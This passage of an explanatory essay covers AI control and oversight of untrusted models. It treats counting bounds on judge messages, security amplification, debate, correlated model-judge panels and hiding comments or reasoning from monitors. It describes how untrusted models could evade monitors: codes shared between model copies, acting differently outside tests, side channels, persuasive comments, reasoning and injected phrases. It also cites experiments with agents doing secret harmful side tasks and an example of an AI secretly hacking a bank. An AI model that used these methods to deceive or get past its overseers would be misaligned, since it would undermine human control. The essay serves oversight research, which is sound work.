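A judge with a fixed rule can still be complex and use other evidence. The engineer can check the server before restarting the database, for example, which may well reduce p. Problems arise when the meaning of the messages changes. If the engineer asks the model to explain instruction 12, the explanation is a new message that the company has not counted. If the judge is a copy of the untrusted model, the two copies may share a code in which instruction 12 means "approve the next change". A judge that uses this code only outside of tests would pass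 the company's 3 billion trials, because it would follow a different rule during them.

Side channels increase the number of possible messages without anyone noticing. If the model can choose the minute of the hour when its instruction arrives, and the engineer's response may depend on the time, the number of messages rises from 1,024 to 1,024 × 60 = 61,440, and the ceiling rises from 0.1 percent to 6.1 percent. If the model can withhold its answer, silence is also a message. Issa and colleagues cite an attack in which the timing of keystrokes over an encrypted connection narrowed the search for a password by a factor of at least 250, about as much as 8 extra bits would. Özgüler's guarantee likewise assumes that the attacker cannot touch the evaluator's code, its clock, the source of its measurements, or the mechanism that carries out its decisions.

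The company must also make sure that p describes the situations that will occur. In one of Özgüler's simulations, the noise changed faster than assumed, and the evaluator could then accept harmful updates. A hostile sender may be able to cause such a mismatch. For example, an untrusted model with access to the server could start a backup and then recommend a restart. In the login example, the model always has this kind of control because it writes the patch that the engineer judges. To apply the bound, the company would have to count the patch as part of the message, and sixty lines of code allow far more than a million possibilities.

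## Can small questions protect a human judge?

The counting bound fails if even one allowed message can make the judge approve anything. Paul Christiano's *security amplification* is meant to keep any judge from reading such a message. A large group answers each question together, and each member sees only a piece of it that should be too small to contain an attack.

An attack is a sequence of messages, such as a threat, a trick or a clever argument for sabotaging the work, that makes a person stop cooperating with whoever they work for. Extra judges don't prevent this by themselves, because Christiano imagines a group made of copies of one careful person, and an argument that corrupts one copy will corrupt all ten. Extra judges do help against random failures. If one person behaves destructively on one random day in a million, nine others can outvote them.

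The proposal is part of a larger plan for training AI called *iterated distillation and amplification*. A person answers hard questions with the help of many assistants (amplification), a model learns to give the same answers quickly (distillation), and copies of that model become the assistants in the next round. A model that imitates a person well will also imitate the person's weaknesses, and Christiano wanted each round to remove some of them.

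Security amplification would not remove weak points that the training itself introduces. It also would not protect the person from the model in training, which Christiano treated as a separate problem. For a company with an untrusted model, it is therefore at most a way to build a more robust judge.

### The argument and its premises

Let k₀ be the complexity of the simplest questions, the ones nobody can split any further, and let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. The argument has four premises:

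1. The group can split any question more complex than k₀ into simpler ones.
2. Every question of complexity k₀ or less is safe, so k₀ is smaller than k_A.
3. If every member of the group cooperates, the group as a whole does too.
4. The same step works again on a group made of groups.

Suppose someone sends the group an input that would corrupt a single member. The group splits the input until every piece is simpler than k_A, the complexity of the simplest attack on a member. No piece can then be an attack, so all the members keep cooperating, and so does the group. An attack on the group must therefore be more complex than k_A.

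Repeating the step should make the simplest attack harder and harder to find. Each round has to multiply the attacker's work for the attack to become too hard to find in a realistic number of rounds. Twenty rounds make an attack about a million times as hard to find if each round doubles the work, but only 21 times as hard if each round adds the original amount again.

It is a substantial assumption that the step can be repeated. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models chains of oversight in which each system supervises a stronger one, and calculates how many links give the best chance of success. In its numerical examples, that chance is below 52 percent when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, and it falls further for larger gaps. (Elo is the chess rating scale, on which a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as many points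 as the opponent.) These chains do not depend on small questions, so the figure is not an estimate for Christiano's scheme, but errors can also build up from link to link in his scheme.

### Complexity as improbability

A question's complexity, as Christiano defines it, depends on how likely a well-meaning person would be to ask it. He imagines asking such a person to pick a question at random. The person might sometimes type random letters, or ask about something that happened in their own life. Half the time, they think of a larger question and pick one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the question Q, then

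k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. A question that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a billion has about 30.

A long question can be simpler than a short one. Suppose the person types eight random letters one time in 20. There are about 209 billion such strings, so any particular one has a probability of about one in 4 trillion and a complexity of 42 bits. A full-page form letter that the person would produce once in a billion tries has a complexity of only 30 bits.

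Limiting the complexity of questions also limits the size of the message set. At most 2^k questions can have a complexity of k bits or less, because each has a probability of at least 2^−k and the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The limit also determines which questions remain, keeping only the most ordinary ones.

The definition extends to an attacker who picks questions at random in some other way. If the attacker asks Q with probability η(Q), the complexity of the attacker's behaviour is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)). An attacker limited to k bits can therefore make any question at most 2^k times as likely as it is under µ. If one in a billion questions drawn from µ is an attack, an attacker with 10 bits succeeds at most about one time in a million. The counting bound comes from the same multiplication.

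Does splitting a question really make it simpler by this measure? Take the subquestion "When did this event happen?" It could come from "Did this event help cause the Great Depression?" or "Was this event a consequence of the Spanish flu?" Every question that leads to it gives the random process another way to reach it. If each question has N subquestions, and Q₁, Q₂ and so on are the questions that lead to the subquestion Q′, then

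µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

The 2 is there because the process picks a subquestion only half the time. With 16 subquestions per question, the process turns a given question into a given subquestion with probability 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32. The subquestion therefore becomes simpler only if more than about 32 equally likely questions lead to it. A reader who sees the subquestion must be unable to tell which of these questions it came from, so each subquestion has to discard about 5 bits (log₂ 32) of information about the original question.

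| Equally likely questions that lead to the subquestion | Effect on complexity |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | may rise by up to 5 bits |
| 32 | no higher than before |
| 64 | falls by at least 1 bit |
| 1,024 | falls by at least 5 bits |

Christiano thought the real situation would be somewhat better, since the process has other ways to reach a simple subquestion. But he was sure this was not the right definition, and he hoped somebody would find one that made the analysis cleaner. The definition matters because, as the first row of the table shows, an attacker can look for questions so unusual that their subquestions could only have come from them. Splitting such a question may not simplify it at all.

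Splitting also takes a lot of work, since ten levels of splitting into 16 produce about a trillion questions. Distillation is supposed to avoid this, because the model trained in one round answers whole questions in the next, and nobody has to work through the entire tree.

### Meta-execution and the magic phrase

Christiano's procedure for splitting questions, *meta-execution*, stores the input as a tree of messages, each containing a little text and some pointers to other messages. A member of the group might see "Is [red] larger than [blue]?" without knowing what either pointer leads to. The member can open a pointer, ask another copy a question about it, or send back an answer. Answers can also contain pointers, so members can pass on information they have never read. In one version, each question has a budget, such as a billion operations, which members divide among the copies they consult.

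To show how this could stop an attack, Christiano imagined an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". The agent does not know about this weakness and so cannot watch out for it. If somebody sends the group a sentence with this phrase in it, the reading goes roughly like this:

1. One copy sees only that there is a string with a list of characters [x], and has other copies sort the characters into words.
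2. Another copy sees a sentence with a list of words [x]. Behind each word is a copy that has read that word alone and can answer questions about it.
3. These answers let the group rebuild the meaning in pieces: something [x] has a property [y], the property [y] is the absence of [z], and [z] is the performing of an action [w].

The group now knows that somebody is not playing solitaire, and no copy has read the three words together.

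Christiano then considered a harder case, in which the agent fails if it merely thinks of the phrase. A copy that sees "not playing" might guess the rest. He proposed that the copies vary their wording at random, so that an attacker cannot steer any of them to a particular unusual phrase. The attacker then has to create a situation in which some copy is likely to produce the phrase by itself, which is probably much harder than writing it down. Christiano accepted that this defence fails if the fatal phrase is as common as "one more", but he thought a judge with such a weakness was not secure enough to start with.

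Under the same treatment, the engineer's group would read the untrusted model's explanation for an odd line of code in pieces. One person might see only "Does [sentence 3] give a reason for [line 41]?" and another "Do older browsers need this setting?" A threat or a flattering remark elsewhere in the explanation would probably reach somebody who had no power over the patch. But the person checking a false statement about browsers might still believe it.

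Christiano thought it was an open question whether meta-execution could work at all while keeping the group cooperative. He later added that it clearly cannot work on its own, though he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible. The magic phrase example is therefore best read as an illustration of how splitting could help, not as a design to use.

### How small is small enough?

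Christiano considered how many randomly generated questions a careful reader, briefed on every danger researchers can think of, could read before one of them turned out to be an attack. He felt fairly safe with 10^8 questions (about 27 bits) and quite unsafe with 10^30 (about 100 bits), but he did not know where in between attacks would start to appear.

Christiano based the lower number on how much testing people could do. One person who generates a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce 2 million. Testers who look for dangerous questions might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so their 2 million tests could be worth 20 million to 2 billion random ones. Christiano would have been surprised if this search found an attack on a careful reader, and he expected that people could strengthen the reader if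 it did.

The answer depends heavily on how good the testers are. Suppose a set of 10^8 questions contains exactly one attack. Two million random tests would have a 2 percent chance of finding it. If each test is ten times as likely as a random one to find it, the probability rises to about 18 percent, and if each is 1,000 times as likely, the testers will almost certainly find it. An attacker with a method for finding that question would not have to rely on chance. To be certain of finding the attack, testers would have to read the whole set. At Christiano's rate, that would take about 500 person-years, which is a large project but not an impossible one. Reading a set of 10^30 questions would take 5 trillion trillion person-years.

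William Saunders, a researcher who studied this kind of oversight, worked out what a reader could see at each of these sizes:

| Kind of message | About 10^8 possibilities | About 10^30 possibilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitrary greyscale pixels with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary phrases from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 words | 7 words |
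| Arbitrary strings of lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |

Ten words is enough for a useful question, but this row is the most generous in the table because it assumes that English is predictable enough for each word to carry only about 2.6 bits. If the structure of English determines only half of what people write, as Shannon estimated in 1948, then 10^8 possibilities amount to about eleven characters. A hostile sender also doesn't have to write typical English. Unless something forces it to, the row for arbitrary phrases applies, and two words leave very little room for a question about a patch.

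### Overseers that a table could replace

Saunders noticed that people had two pictures of the human in Christiano's plan. A *high-bandwidth overseer* has between 15 minutes and a day to read a request in ordinary language, and can read as much of the material as time allows. This person needs little more than a willingness to help. A *low-bandwidth overseer* may only see messages from a small, fixed set. The limit applies to the original question and to every answer from another copy. Any other information has to be passed through pointers.

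If the set of messages is fixed, a lookup table could replace the person. Somebody could show the person every message in advance and write down each response. With 10^8 entries of 100 bytes each, the table would take up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Saunders used this to test people's intuitions, arguing that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

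The table helps security because the company can check every entry in advance, as with any small message set, and no argument can change an entry later. An attack could succeed only if the table already paired a message with a harmful response. The table therefore automatically meets one condition of the counting bound, that the judge follows a fixed rule.

The table lacks common sense. A person reading a question with a typo can usually tell what the writer meant, but a table has no entry for the misspelled version unless somebody added one. Saunders concluded that humans would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, in tiny steps, and that a model trained on low-bandwidth overseers would learn those steps rather than really learning to reason from humans. Humans would need to know how to split tasks safely, what exactly counts as being helpful, and how to approach philosophical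 questions that no table entry can settle. A high-bandwidth overseer might handle many of these problems as they came up.

People could also try high-bandwidth oversight straight away. Its drawback is the one that led Christiano to small questions. If an attack reaches one copy, that copy can pass it on to the others, and the more copies work on a problem, the more likely it is that one of them goes wrong.

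Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the plan, suggested having a group of high-bandwidth overseers write the table for the low-bandwidth ones. This would help if unaided humans are not clever enough to write it. But a corrupted group would write a corrupted table, which might contain an attack on the people who check it. One reply was that the group would only have to stay safe for one limited job, which a group of 10^15 members might manage even if a group of 10^20 would probably fail.

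### Skills that do not come in pieces

Dai's best-known objection concerns translation. A good translator has learned from thousands of examples and often cannot explain why one phrase sounds right. This skill works only when the translator looks at the whole sentence. If a group splits the sentence so that no member reads all of it, nobody can use the skill, however large the group is.

Christiano accepted this and proposed to keep splitting anyway. The group would translate badly, and after enough rounds it might know no French at all and be able only to recommend a dictionary. He described the result as an impoverished overseer who can respond only to the billion most common questions. He hoped that enough of these overseers together could still reason about anything. Such a group could learn how to use outside sources, including human translators, and weigh the risk of trusting them.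 Losing particular skills would then be tolerable, as long as the group could still acquire new ones.

Dai replied that the ability to be helpful may be just like the ability to translate. When people try to help somebody, they work out what that person wants, notice when a request is ambiguous, and balance the request against the person's other interests. They do much of this by intuition that they cannot spell out. An overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally without realizing it. Consulting outside experts does not fix this, because an attacker can corrupt an expert who is shown large pieces of a task, and an expert who is shown only small pieces cannot use that intuition. Dai also asked what the overseers would still contribute if outsiders had to supply nearly everything that matters.

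Dai and Christiano then disagreed about how bad the resulting mistakes would be. Dai gave the example of an AI asked to make money that secretly hacks a bank because it does not know its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence that a capable system should usually avoid. He wanted a small core of reasoning that does not work against its user and becomes more competent with each round. Such an AI might still make a serious mistake, but it would not hide the mistake or resist correction. Christiano called Dai's objection reasonable but not decisive.

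Christiano drew some optimism from a game in which two players try to convince a judge of what is in an image the judge cannot see. One player says the image shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then that the left ear is bounded by two lines at a 60-degree angle, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed the honest player could win quite easily. Dai thought this would work only for differences that people can put into words. Most people can tell two similar-looking faces apart at a glance without being able to say how, so an honest player would have nothing to base an argument on.

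A company might accept an overseer that cannot translate, but not if competitors' AI systems do the same work much better. Some researchers sympathetic to the plan thought that low-bandwidth oversight was unlikely to be competitive. Christiano set a strict standard for himself, that the extra resources needed for safety, as a share of the total, should shrink towards zero as AI systems become more complex. He would have been pessimistic even if safety multiplied the resources needed by a constant factor of ten. The group can be extremely slow because the trained model replaces it in use, so competitiveness depends on how well the model learns from the group.

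Creative work makes this harder. When a scientist has a sudden idea after months of thought, nobody can break the idea down into steps. A group could make up for this by generating huge numbers of candidate ideas and checking each one. But a search that keeps whatever the checkers approve will also find any ideas that fool them, which brings back the pressure on human judgement that small questions were supposed to relieve.

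### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

The group can do harm even if no member ever encounters an attack. Christiano gave the example of a group that asks "What does the user want?" and then "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Each question looks harmless, but the first answer will be somewhat wrong, and the group will then pursue the wrong goal as hard as it can. It may even resist correction, because correction would interfere with that goal. Christiano thought the members should instead ask what to do given their best guess about the user's values, which allows for the guess being wrong.

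Another danger is that the group may run a program that no member understands. Members who follow pointers and carry out small steps can together perform any computation. If an input describes a harmful program and the group treats it as instructions, each member may carry out one innocent-looking step without learning what the program is for. Narrow questions may make this worse, since a member who could read the whole input might recognize the program and refuse to run it.

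Christiano replied that a group turns against its users only if something pushes it in that direction, such as a search for whatever achieves a goal. He wanted to start with members that do no such searching and combine them without introducing any. His reply does not show that this is possible, and he regarded the problem as open.

This objection is especially serious for channel limits. Each member's channel is narrow, but the group still receives the entire input, because members use pointers to pass it along without looking at it. A group that reviews the sixty-line patch still receives all sixty lines. The low limit on what each member sees gives the company a reason to trust the members, but it doesn't limit what the untrusted model can make the group as a whole do.

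### Arguments that survive every check

An argument can also mislead a judge more subtly than a magic phrase would. Christiano worried that very capable systems could make arguments that would persuade people whether or not the conclusion was true. Meta-execution would use questions such as "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" and examine the sequence of answers, rather than relying on whether the argument felt convincing. If one step fooled a member, the next round could split it further.

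But the argument could be just as convincing at the next level. People might examine their own reasoning and find it sound, then examine that examination and find it sound too, and so on forever. Further rounds would then never make the argument harder to use, and the scheme would be only as secure as the argument is hard to find. Christiano could not think of a plausible example. He also wondered whether an argument that passes every such check still counts as a trick, since people would believe it for reasons they endorse.

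That may be a fair point in philosophy, but a bad patch to the login code still lets intruders in, even if the argument for it passes every check.

Some intuitions cannot be split into smaller parts. A person may immediately know their answer to a question that takes 20 seconds to ask, but have no idea where the answer came from. Christiano suggested asking the question in many random variations, looking for reasons why the intuition might be unreliable, and treating the answer as one piece of evidence. These precautions help when a question is badly worded, but do little if people have the same wrong intuition in every version.

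More recent work assumes that people will make such mistakes. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* studies debate, in which two AI systems argue for and against a claim and humans answer the small questions at the end of the argument. It assumes that humans are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. This is a weaker assumption than that humans answer every small question correctly.

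In the proposed defence, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose a set of questions, making up no more than the fraction ε, and replace the human answers to them with anything he likes. Alice can win only if her argument holds up whatever replacements Bob makes. If she wins, the judge can believe the claim even though some human answers may be wrong. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when such a robust argument exists. The rule is hard on honest debaters, because the questions relevant to one patch may be such a tiny fraction of all possible questions that Bob could overrule every relevant answer.

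The fraction is also undefined until someone specifies the set of questions it is measured over. If people are wrong about only one in 1,000 of the questions they normally meet, trained debaters might still steer every argument to that kind of question, and the humans would then always be wrong. UK AISI distinguishes the questions people naturally receive from those that debate produces, and notes that the two can be very different. Christiano's measure µ has the same weakness because it describes what a well-meaning person would ask, and an attacker will prefer questions that such a person would almost never think of.

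Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when there are often no known correct answers to compare with. One suggestion in reply was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions, which works in some cases. Another was to demand as much robustness as possible without stopping useful work. The company would then learn how much protection it can have while still getting useful work done, but not how much it needs.

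### What people have tried

The closest human experiment comes from the research organisation Ought (2020), whose team included Saunders. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, using subclaims and quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

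Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With arguments of up to two levels and about four steps on average, the group could tell some true claims from false ones. At the most favourable setting, it accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones. But the researchers chose that setting after seeing the results, and it passed a step only if nearly all the judges rated it above 23 percent. At a different setting, which required about three quarters of the judges to rate a step above 50 percent, the group accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so small changes in the rule changed the outcome a lot.

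Many of the errors came from splitting the review into pieces. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotes supporting it, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", but meant that they were immature adults. The evidence against the claim was scattered through the review, and no short quote could convey it. In eight of the nine false claims the group accepted at the stricter-looking setting, judges did not notice that an important piece of evidence was missing. A quotation cannot show that something is absent from a text, so the second expert could not point this out. Ought suggested letting that expert explain the problem in words, which would probably help but would also increase the bandwidth to the judge.

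These judges saw far more text than a low-bandwidth overseer would. Even on Saunders's generous count, a single 200-character quote, or about 35 words, comes close to the size that Christiano considered unsafe. The experiment also measured accuracy rather than security, since the experts who argued for false claims were trying to mislead the judges about a film, not to turn them against the experiment.

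Christiano thought the security claim would be quite easy to test with human volunteers as the members of the group. The organisers would pick a simple idea, feed the group inputs designed to force that idea on a member, and see whether the group could still make good decisions without any member encountering it. He spent part of a summer experimenting with meta-execution in a programming project and came away more optimistic, but nobody was attacking that system. No published experiment has measured whether corrupting such a group takes more work than corrupting one of its members. Nobody has carried out the search through 100 million questions either, so even the lower of Christiano's two thresholds is still a guess.

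## Model judges, short text and restricted inputs

Christiano's argument is about a careful human reader, but the first judge of the login patch is a model. Models differ from people in two relevant ways. Anyone with access to a model can query it as often as their budget allows, and the model may not remember earlier attempts. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so a vote among them adds little because a phrase that misleads one copy will probably mislead the rest.

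### A judge that anyone can query

An attacker gets only a few tries at manipulating an engineer, because someone who has read ten strange explanations will be wary of the next one. A model judge can start each review with no memory of earlier ones, which gives the attacker many more tries.

How far an attacker can exploit this depends on its access to the judge. FAR.AI, a research organisation, distinguishes three levels in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The attacker may know only roughly how the judge works, may be able to send it queries, or may have its weights and source code. The company can reduce this access by keeping the judge's weights away from the untrusted model, limiting how often the model may resubmit a patch, and never revealing the suspicion score. FAR.AI would not rely on secrecy alone, because researchers have often attacked models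 they knew little about.

FAR.AI raises the possibility that humans, like models, may have inputs that reliably fool them, and that these are just harder to find because experiments on people are expensive. If so, Christiano's confidence in a careful reader partly reflects how few tests researchers can run on people.

More capable judges are not necessarily harder to fool. FAR.AI cites an experiment with the Go program KataGo. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97 percent of its games against a superhuman version. Other Go programs had the same weakness. FAR.AI had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit because they are designed to withstand an opponent.

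FAR.AI also assessed the version of Christiano's plan in which a model imitates a person and then sends questions to copies of itself, and rated the risk of exploitation as medium. The model has no incentive to send its copies questions that make them fail, but it has good information about its own weaknesses, and one corrupted answer could spread through the rest of the tree of copies.

### What a panel of models is worth

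If one model judge is unreliable, the company could ask several and take a vote. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent votes such a panel is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with independent errors (ρ = 0) count as ten votes, while copies that always make the same mistakes (ρ = 1) count as one vote, however many there are.

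Models from different developers do better than copies, but not by much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the second sentence related to the first. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member 71.8 percent. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 percent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

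Better models can make more correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. The models were right 92 percent of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.4 independent ones. When a panel already included a model, adding a version retrained from a different random starting point was worth only 0.11 of a vote.

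Mixing strong and weak judges increased independence more. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the panel went from being worth 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. But the mixed panel of eleven was less accurate than the three leading models from different companies, which reached 93.3 percent by majority vote compared with the panel's 91.5 percent.

A panel can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check labels for online shopping. Its panel of 21 model and prompt combinations was worth about 2.6 independent votes, but it did better than any individual judge on the panel.

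All of these figures measure honest mistakes on ordinary inputs. A hostile model will try to choose an input on which the judges fail together, so a panel may protect against an attack less well than the formula predicts. But an input tuned to fool one judge may not fool an unrelated one. For both reasons, a company that can afford five judges should use different models rather than five copies of the same one.

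### Short text is not a small message set

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 16.6. Christiano felt fairly safe with 10^8 possible messages, which is equivalent to only 1.6 tokens. He felt quite unsafe with 10^30, which is equivalent to 6 tokens, since 100,000^6 = 10^30.

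Six tokens make four or five English words. If the company limits explanations to 20 words, or about 27 tokens, the untrusted model can choose among 10^135 messages. Most are gibberish, but a length limit allows those too.

The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that short added phrases and injected instructions have reliably misled model judges. A length cap alone is not enough to protect a model judge, because a cap that allows a useful sentence also allows such phrases and instructions.

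It doesn't show that capping the number of allowed messages fails. If the company has written all 1,024 messages itself, the untrusted model cannot add a phrase to any of them. One of these messages might happen to mislead the judge, but the company can test for that.

The finding weakens one argument for small sets, that so few messages are unlikely to include an attack. That argument depends on how rare attacks are, and Christiano's estimate of their rarity was for a careful human. A set of 10^8 arbitrary strings would need testing before anyone trusted a model to read them.

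### What it costs to test everything

The best argument for model judges is that the company can also query them without limit, and can do so before the untrusted model does. Human testers would need about 500 person-years to read 10^8 messages. A model can read them for the price of the queries, which has fallen sharply. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated the cost of scoring 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI. In January 2025, the cheapest way cost 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents per question.

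At that price, testing a judge on 10^8 messages costs about $40,000.

| Length in tokens | Possible messages | Cost of one query each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10^5 | $40 |
| 1.6 | 10^8 | $40,000 |
| 2 | 10^10 | $4 million |
| 4 | 10^20 | $40 quadrillion |
| 6 | 10^30 | $4 × 10^26 |

Four tokens already cost more than 300 times what the world economy produces in a year. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 13-fold a year on average. If that continued, 10^30 queries would cost $40,000 in about 20 years. But they also found that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly over time. Energy is a harder limit. Even at one joule per query, 10^30 queries would use more energy than humanity would use in a billion years at today's rate.

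The $40,000 is a low estimate, because a judge that reads sixty lines of code costs more per query than one that answers an exam question. Roodman and Bye also warn against treating their figures as exact.

A more serious problem is that one query per message tests each message in only one context. A model's answer depends on its whole input, including the company's instructions and the patch. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a benchmark of model judges under attack, found that their robustness varied substantially with the prompt template, the standard wording that surrounds the text to be judged. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that the template alone has an effect of up to 40 percentage points. A company that tests its judge with one template therefore learns rather little about how the judge will behave with another, or how a new version of the judge will behave.

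Testing each message in more than one context multiplies the number of tests. If the company tries each of the 10^8 messages with 1,000 different patches, the cost rises from $40,000 to $40 million. The counting bound requires 3 million random trials per message when p is one in a million. Those trials would cost about $19,000 for 16 messages and about $1.2 million for 1,024, which a large company could afford for an important system. For 10^8 messages, they would cost $120 billion.

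Even then, random trials cover only the kinds of patches the company thought to include. The untrusted model writes the real patch, so the counting bound had to treat the patch as part of the message.

The company could test the judge completely if it showed the judge only the message. If the software running the judge always gives the same answer to the same input, each message needs only one query. A lookup table could then replace the judge, as it could replace a low-bandwidth overseer. But a judge that sees only the message cannot notice anything wrong with the patch, and showing it anything more makes it harder to test as well as more useful.

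### Hiding part of the work

The company may therefore want to decide piece by piece what its monitor sees. Let Y be whether the patch is hostile, A the code and B the comments. The information that both pieces together give about Y is

I(Y; A, B) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; B | A)

The last term is what the comments add for someone who has already read the code. It is never negative, so a perfect monitor would never do better with the comments hidden. Such a monitor would work out what a hostile model might write and discount the comments accordingly.

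*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) distinguishes an ideal monitor, which makes the best possible use of what it reads, from practical monitors of limited ability, and analyses the gap between them. The case for hiding text from a monitor depends entirely on that gap. Hiding the comments makes sense if they would mislead the actual monitor more than they would inform it, which has to be measured for each monitor and each kind of text.

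### Code without comments

Comments are free text that does not affect how the program runs, so the untrusted model can write anything in them without changing what the patch does. Removing comments removes any false explanations and instructions to the monitor that they contain. Some free text remains in variable and function names and in error messages.

Deleting comments also removes real evidence. A comment states what a line is for, which helps the monitor notice when the line does something else. Sometimes the comment itself reveals the model's intent. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on 7,500 transcripts of AI agents at work, half of them from agents that had carried out a secret harmful task. The best monitors' reasoning showed that successful detections sometimes relied on comments or names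 that mentioned making the behaviour "subtle". The same monitors missed some harmful actions that the agents openly disclosed but described as harmless, or that came with a plausible technical reason. Comments can contain both kinds of text, so deleting them removes some misleading explanations as well as some evidence.

In *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges*, Rahman, Sakib and two colleagues (2026) measured how much models rely on code comments. They wrote a small program for moving assets between blockchains, then made four versions with one security flaw each. Models correctly diagnosed the flaw 60 percent of the time when the code included its comments and 24 percent of the time when it didn't.

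That gap overstates what a company would lose by removing comments, because some of the comments described the flaw, which a hostile model would not do. Nobody wrote the comments to deceive, so the experiment also cannot show how much influence removing them would prevent. The 24 percent is probably more useful, because it indicates how well these models understand code without explanations. The models also frequently raised alarms about the version with no planted flaw, so an alarm alone was weak evidence of one.

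The company could go further and show the monitor only what the patch does when it runs, which would also remove the names. Rahman and Sakib tried something similar by giving models the record of one session, with the instructions, logs and account balances but no source code. The models did well on one of the four flaws and averaged 6 percent on the other three. A record of what happened often doesn't show which check was missing. For example, the record shows a changed key whether an attacker took over the administrator's account or the administrator handed it to a colleague.

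An easy compromise is to run the monitor twice, once with the comments and once without, and send the patch to an engineer if either run flags it. A persuasive comment cannot lower the suspicion score from the run without comments. However, this produces more false alarms. If each run flags 5 percent of honest patches, the two together will flag up to 10 percent.

### Actions without reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act, and it can be much longer than the patch. If a hostile model knows that a monitor reads its reasoning, it can use that text to make its actions look innocent, so hiding the reasoning from the monitor closes this channel.

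Storf and colleagues had a different reason for withholding the model's reasoning from their monitors. They did not want to depend on it, because a model's stated reasoning does not always match what drives its decisions, training can make it illegible, and future models may not reason in readable text at all. Their monitors still detected a good deal from actions alone. The best scored about 0.87 on a scale where guessing scores 0.1 and perfect detection scores 1, counting only settings that flag at most 20 percent of innocent transcripts.

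What the reasoning adds is evidence about purpose. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured this in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). Each agent got an ordinary main task, such as finding out how many votes people cast in an Austrian election, and a side task to complete without being noticed, such as installing a software package with a known security hole. Monitors knew only the main task and rated how likely it was that the agent was also doing something else. METR set the threshold for each monitor so that it flagged 5 percent of innocent runs, then counted how many successful side tasks the monitors caught:

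| Agent | Caught with reasoning hidden | Caught with reasoning visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

These figures include a correction made in July 2026. The two rows are not directly comparable because they cover different sets of runs and METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning. The thresholds are also noisy, since each depended on about six innocent runs.

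METR found that when the strongest monitor missed something, the agent had usually done most of the side task internally and left only a short answer in a file. No monitor can be expected to find much in such a file. Storf and colleagues likewise found that access to an agent's reasoning helped monitors when the agent revealed its side task there but left no evidence in its actions.

METR had not trained or prompted its agents to disguise their reasoning, so the experiment measured how much honest reasoning helps monitors, but not how much dishonest reasoning could mislead them. For a rough calculation, suppose some hostile agents write reasoning so persuasive that monitors catch them only 10 percent of the time, and the rest reason as openly as METR's did. For GPT-5, showing monitors the reasoning would still improve detection overall unless more than 40 percent of hostile agents were persuasive.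 For Claude Sonnet 4.5, where visible reasoning added only 6 points, the limit would be about 9 percent.

More text can also overwhelm a weak monitor, and trusted models are usually weak. Twenty-three percent of METR's transcripts were too long for GPT-3.5 Turbo's input, mostly because of the added reasoning, and METR counted those runs as unsuspicious.

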